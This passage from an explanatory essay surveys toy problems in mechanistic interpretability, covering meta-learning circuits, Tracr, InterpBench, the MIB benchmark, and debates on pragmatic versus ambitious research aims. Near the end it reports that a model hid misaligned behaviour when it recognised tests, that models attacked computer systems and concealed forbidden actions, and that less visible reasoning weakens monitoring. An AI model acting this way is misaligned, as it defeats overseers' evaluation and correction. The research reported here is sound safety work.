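Networks restricted to this circuit matched the calculated values almost exactly. When the answer to a task is known, researchers can also predict how accurate a partial strategy will be. In the main version of the task, where items share labels, networks reached 75% accuracy in this phase with 64 items. Some labels in that version are presumably more common in one task than in another, which would give the network an additional clue.

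The label-only circuit may also help explain why language models' few-shot performance falls only slightly when the examples have random labels, as Sewon Min and colleagues found in 2022. In the toy problem, accuracy on prompts with shuffled labels rose in phase 2, when the network began to use the labels without their items. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that language models contain similar circuits. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but so far it depends on a resemblance between two accuracy results.

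The three phases are less universal than the two heads in Gaussian Match-and-Copy. They appeared whenever there was more than one task, but the network skipped phase 2 with 128 or more items, as the calculation would suggest, and phase 1 with 32. Noisier items or a more skewed distribution could remove one or both early phases, apparently by making memorising harder.

With two heads per layer, the jumps in accuracy mostly disappeared. One head didn't use the context, while the other briefly showed the label-only pattern before using all of the context. So a circuit can change abruptly even when accuracy changes smoothly.

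### How far the meta-learning result reaches

The network memorises three tables during training and uses the examples in its prompt only to choose between them, so it never has to learn a new task from the prompt. This makes it closer to the task recognition head of Gibson and colleagues, which also retrieves something the network has stored, than the name "meta-learning" suggests. Naming capitals works similarly in a language model, which has already stored the capitals and only has to identify the task from the prompt. The toy is therefore a fair model of few-shot tasks of that kind, but a poor model of tasks with an invented rule.

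Minegishi and colleagues also tested a language model, the 48-layer GPT2-XL. They gave it prompts with two labelled film reviews and a third to classify. Attention from each label to its own review was highest in the early layers, and attention from the end of the prompt to the labels was higher in the middle and later layers. This is the same order as in the toy model.

This check is weak because it averages over all the heads in a layer, and a head that merely attends to nearby words would also connect a label to the review before it. The experiment also removed nothing, so it can't show that the pattern affects the answer. A natural next test would be to use attention knockout, as Crosbie and Shutova did on induction heads, to stop labels from attending to their items, and then measure few-shot accuracy on tasks with new answers, such as capitals. If the toy problem is right, accuracy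 should fall, but less on tasks where the labels alone reveal the task. Tracing the inputs of function vector heads would test whether they read the joined pairs.

### Circuits planted on purpose

In both of these tasks, researchers know the right output and have to discover the circuit. Some toy problems also supply the circuit, to test circuit-finding methods. *Tracr* (2023) is a compiler that turns a short, readable program into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what attention and MLP layers can do. One program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". Because the compiler sets what each component does, a researcher can run a circuit-finding method on the compiled network and check whether its answer is correct.

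Writing enough programs takes work. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) contains 121 programs and their compiled networks. Thurnherr and Scheurer tried using GPT-4-turbo to write the programs, but it got only 57 of 101 test programs right, even with 20 examples and five attempts each. Models have improved so much since 2024 that writing the programs is unlikely to remain the obstacle.

Making a toy problem realistic is harder. Most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, and no features overlap. A method could do well on such a network by relying on the zeros and then fail on a trained one.

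Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained ordinary-looking networks to contain a chosen circuit. They assigned each step of a program to a component of the network. During training, they ran the program on one input but replaced the value of a step with its value from another input. They made the same swap in the network, at the assigned component, and penalised the network if its output differed from the program's.

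That isn't quite enough, because the remaining components can still interfere. Suppose the network should compute 3*x* + 2, and one component does so while two unassigned ones add *x* and subtract *x*. For *x* = 2, the network gives the correct output, 8. But if a researcher replaces the value of the component that adds *x* with its value for *x* = 5, the output becomes 11, even though that component isn't part of the planted circuit. Gupta and colleagues also swap the values of unassigned components during training and penalise any change in the output.

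The result is 86 networks, 85 with circuits from compiled programs and one with a simplified version of the Mary-and-John circuit. Gupta and colleagues compared five circuit-finding methods on the 16 main networks. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, clearly beat a method that learns which whole components to keep. Earlier comparisons on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand had been much less clear. A faster gradient-based method did badly in its basic form, but a refined version was competitive with ACDC.

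These networks test methods, so if ACDC recovers a planted circuit, we learn something about ACDC but nothing about how GPT-2 works. The planted circuits therefore don't need to occur in language models, but the method that does best on them should also do best on natural circuits. Gupta and colleagues offer some evidence that it might. When they removed the components that ACDC rejected, the accuracy of their networks tracked that of normally trained networks more closely than the accuracy of compiled networks did. However, each network performs only one task and, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, has too few features to show superposition, so a method that fails when features overlap could still pass.

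### Testing methods on real models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) around four real language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and four tasks: the Mary-and-John sentences, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. They chose the last two partly because hardly anyone had studied them, so methods could not already be tuned to them. Not every model suits every task. GPT-2 small gets 92% on the Mary-and-John sentences but no more than 10% on any other task, so there is little point in looking for its arithmetic circuit.

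Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so the benchmark measures how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on its own. Let *m* be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer that would be right for an altered prompt. The faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a network *N* is

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the network with everything ablated. If *m* is 3 for the whole network, −3 for the ablated one and 1.5 for the circuit, then *f* is 4.5/6, or 0.75.

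Mueller and colleagues compute this for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and summarise the results with two scores. The first rewards high faithfulness, and the second penalises any distance from 1. They differ when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, like the "cancellers" among function vector heads. Such a circuit might have a faithfulness of 1.2, which means it outperforms the model. That improves the first score but worsens the second, because the circuit describes what the model does less accurately. Many earlier studies used the word "faithfulness" for both.

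A second part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model stores an intermediate result, such as the carried 1 in 12 + 9. The best method on this part learned from labelled examples. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons, which fits the recent evidence that neurons are less tangled than researchers assumed.

MIB also includes one network with a planted Mary-and-John circuit, trained as in InterpBench. It is the only network in the benchmark that can be used to check whether a method ranks the true connections above the false ones. Networks with planted circuits are artificial, and the true circuits in MIB's natural networks are unknown, so a new method should have to do well on both kinds. If a new toy problem is offered as a test of methods, the existing methods should at least rank in roughly the same order on it as they do on real models,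 or the paper should explain why they don't.

### Are toy problems worth the effort?

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, has argued that mechanistic interpretability has been relatively unproductive partly because of toy problems, hand-picked models and tasks, and methods that don't scale. Casper had set two small challenges for interpretability researchers and thought future ones should not be toys. On this view, researchers who propose a new toy problem would have to show early on that their method works on something larger.

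A reader objected that toy problems are cheap, accessible to people without much computing power, and good for trying out immature ideas. The reader added that researchers can always drop the solutions that don't scale. But researchers may be slow to do so, especially when the measure of progress comes from the same set of ideas as the method.

Neel Nanda made an early case for studying toy *language* models, which have one to four layers and are trained on ordinary text. These models might contain circuits that recur in larger models, as induction heads do, and researchers learn which tools to trust by working on them. Nanda guessed that the lessons carry over well enough to justify a lot of work, provided researchers carefully test whether they do. In an interview, Nanda called it a crucial mistake to plan research on toy models without ever checking real models.

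One of Nanda's suggestions amounts to interpolation, though he doesn't use the word. He suggests looking for mistakes that a small model makes and seeing how a slightly larger one fixes them. For example, "Claire" may be a single token after a space but two tokens elsewhere, so a two-layer model may fail to recognise the name when it recurs in the other form. If a three-layer model succeeds, the third layer must contribute something. Choosing a toy problem this way therefore also gives the researcher a next step, which is to study the larger model on the same text.

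Researchers discovered induction heads by studying a two-layer network and have since found them in much larger models, which counts against Casper's general charge. But the most ambitious claim about induction heads needed major revision, which gives his side some support.

### The pragmatic turn

By December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had moved further from toy problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team now prefers to work on problems in current models and to track progress towards a practical goal with an objective test, which it calls a "proxy task". In one of its examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with being evaluated, the rate of misaligned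 behaviour rose to about 8%. They got the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and didn't need a detailed account of the model.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders shows why it insists on such tests. It spent much of 2024 making the autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations more accurately, but could not say how useful a given reduction in error was. It learned more by testing whether they helped with a task. For example, they mostly didn't help detect things in text unlike the training data. They were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

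*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doesn't include toy models and tiny language models, even GPT-2 small, among the settings it considers useful for many purposes, because the risk of "studying weird quirks that will not generalise" is too high. It doesn't rule out such projects, but holds them to a higher standard. A new toy problem would need a stated practical goal and a test outside interpretability. Correctly predicting which change to a prompt stops an unwanted behaviour would be enough, but showing that an attention head has a high score would not. If the toy problem is meant to justify a new method, that method also has to beat simple ones such as prompting.

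That standard suits a team that wants its work to be useful within about ten years. The two-layer models of 2021 would probably have failed it, because the researchers who studied them could not have named a practical test in advance. The team does allow exploration without a fixed goal, but aims for signs of success within two weeks.

### The case for understanding small models first

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which often reveals that several assumptions were wrong at once. Knowledge of why a method works is also more likely to remain useful when future AI systems differ from current ones.

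Gao's team trains new models in which most weights are zero. The heads in Wang and colleagues' Mary-and-John circuit have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total. In the sparse models, behaviours of roughly similar complexity need about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao's team also uses a stricter test, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average over all the training text, not just over similar sentences. Gao hopes for a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's first language model, from which researchers might learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

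Gao admits that these are new models built to be readable, so researchers still need to show that ordinary models solve the same tasks in the same way. A commenter raised the more basic objection that a model contains more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind, and that backup components make even approximate explanations unreliable in practice.

The Alignment Research Center sides with Gao in its choice of problems, the tiny AlgZoo networks. For researchers with this aim, a toy problem needs a demanding definition of success, such as estimating a network's accuracy from its weights or finding a circuit that still works when the activations of everything else are fixed at their averages. It doesn't need to resemble a language model closely. Gao says that every method currently scores zero on the strongest measures the field can think of. A toy problem on which some method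 scored above zero would therefore be progress, even if researchers learned little from it about today's models.

### Anthropic's new priorities

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) describes a pragmatic shift by the Anthropic team that discovered induction heads and built the superposition toy. The team has moved from trying to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks to work that can help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what they were "thinking". Another is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people may catch less by reading the reasoning it does write out.

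Lindsey's priorities would favour toys that improve such investigations soon, which would make another account of how a two-layer network copies hard to justify. A small model trained to carry out a known computation that it never writes down would be easier to justify, because researchers could check whether a monitoring tool detects the computation and how often it raises a false alarm. They could use the technique from InterpBench to plant the computation. The tool would then have to pass a second test on a full-size model, in which one team trains in a hidden goal or fact and another team has to find it.
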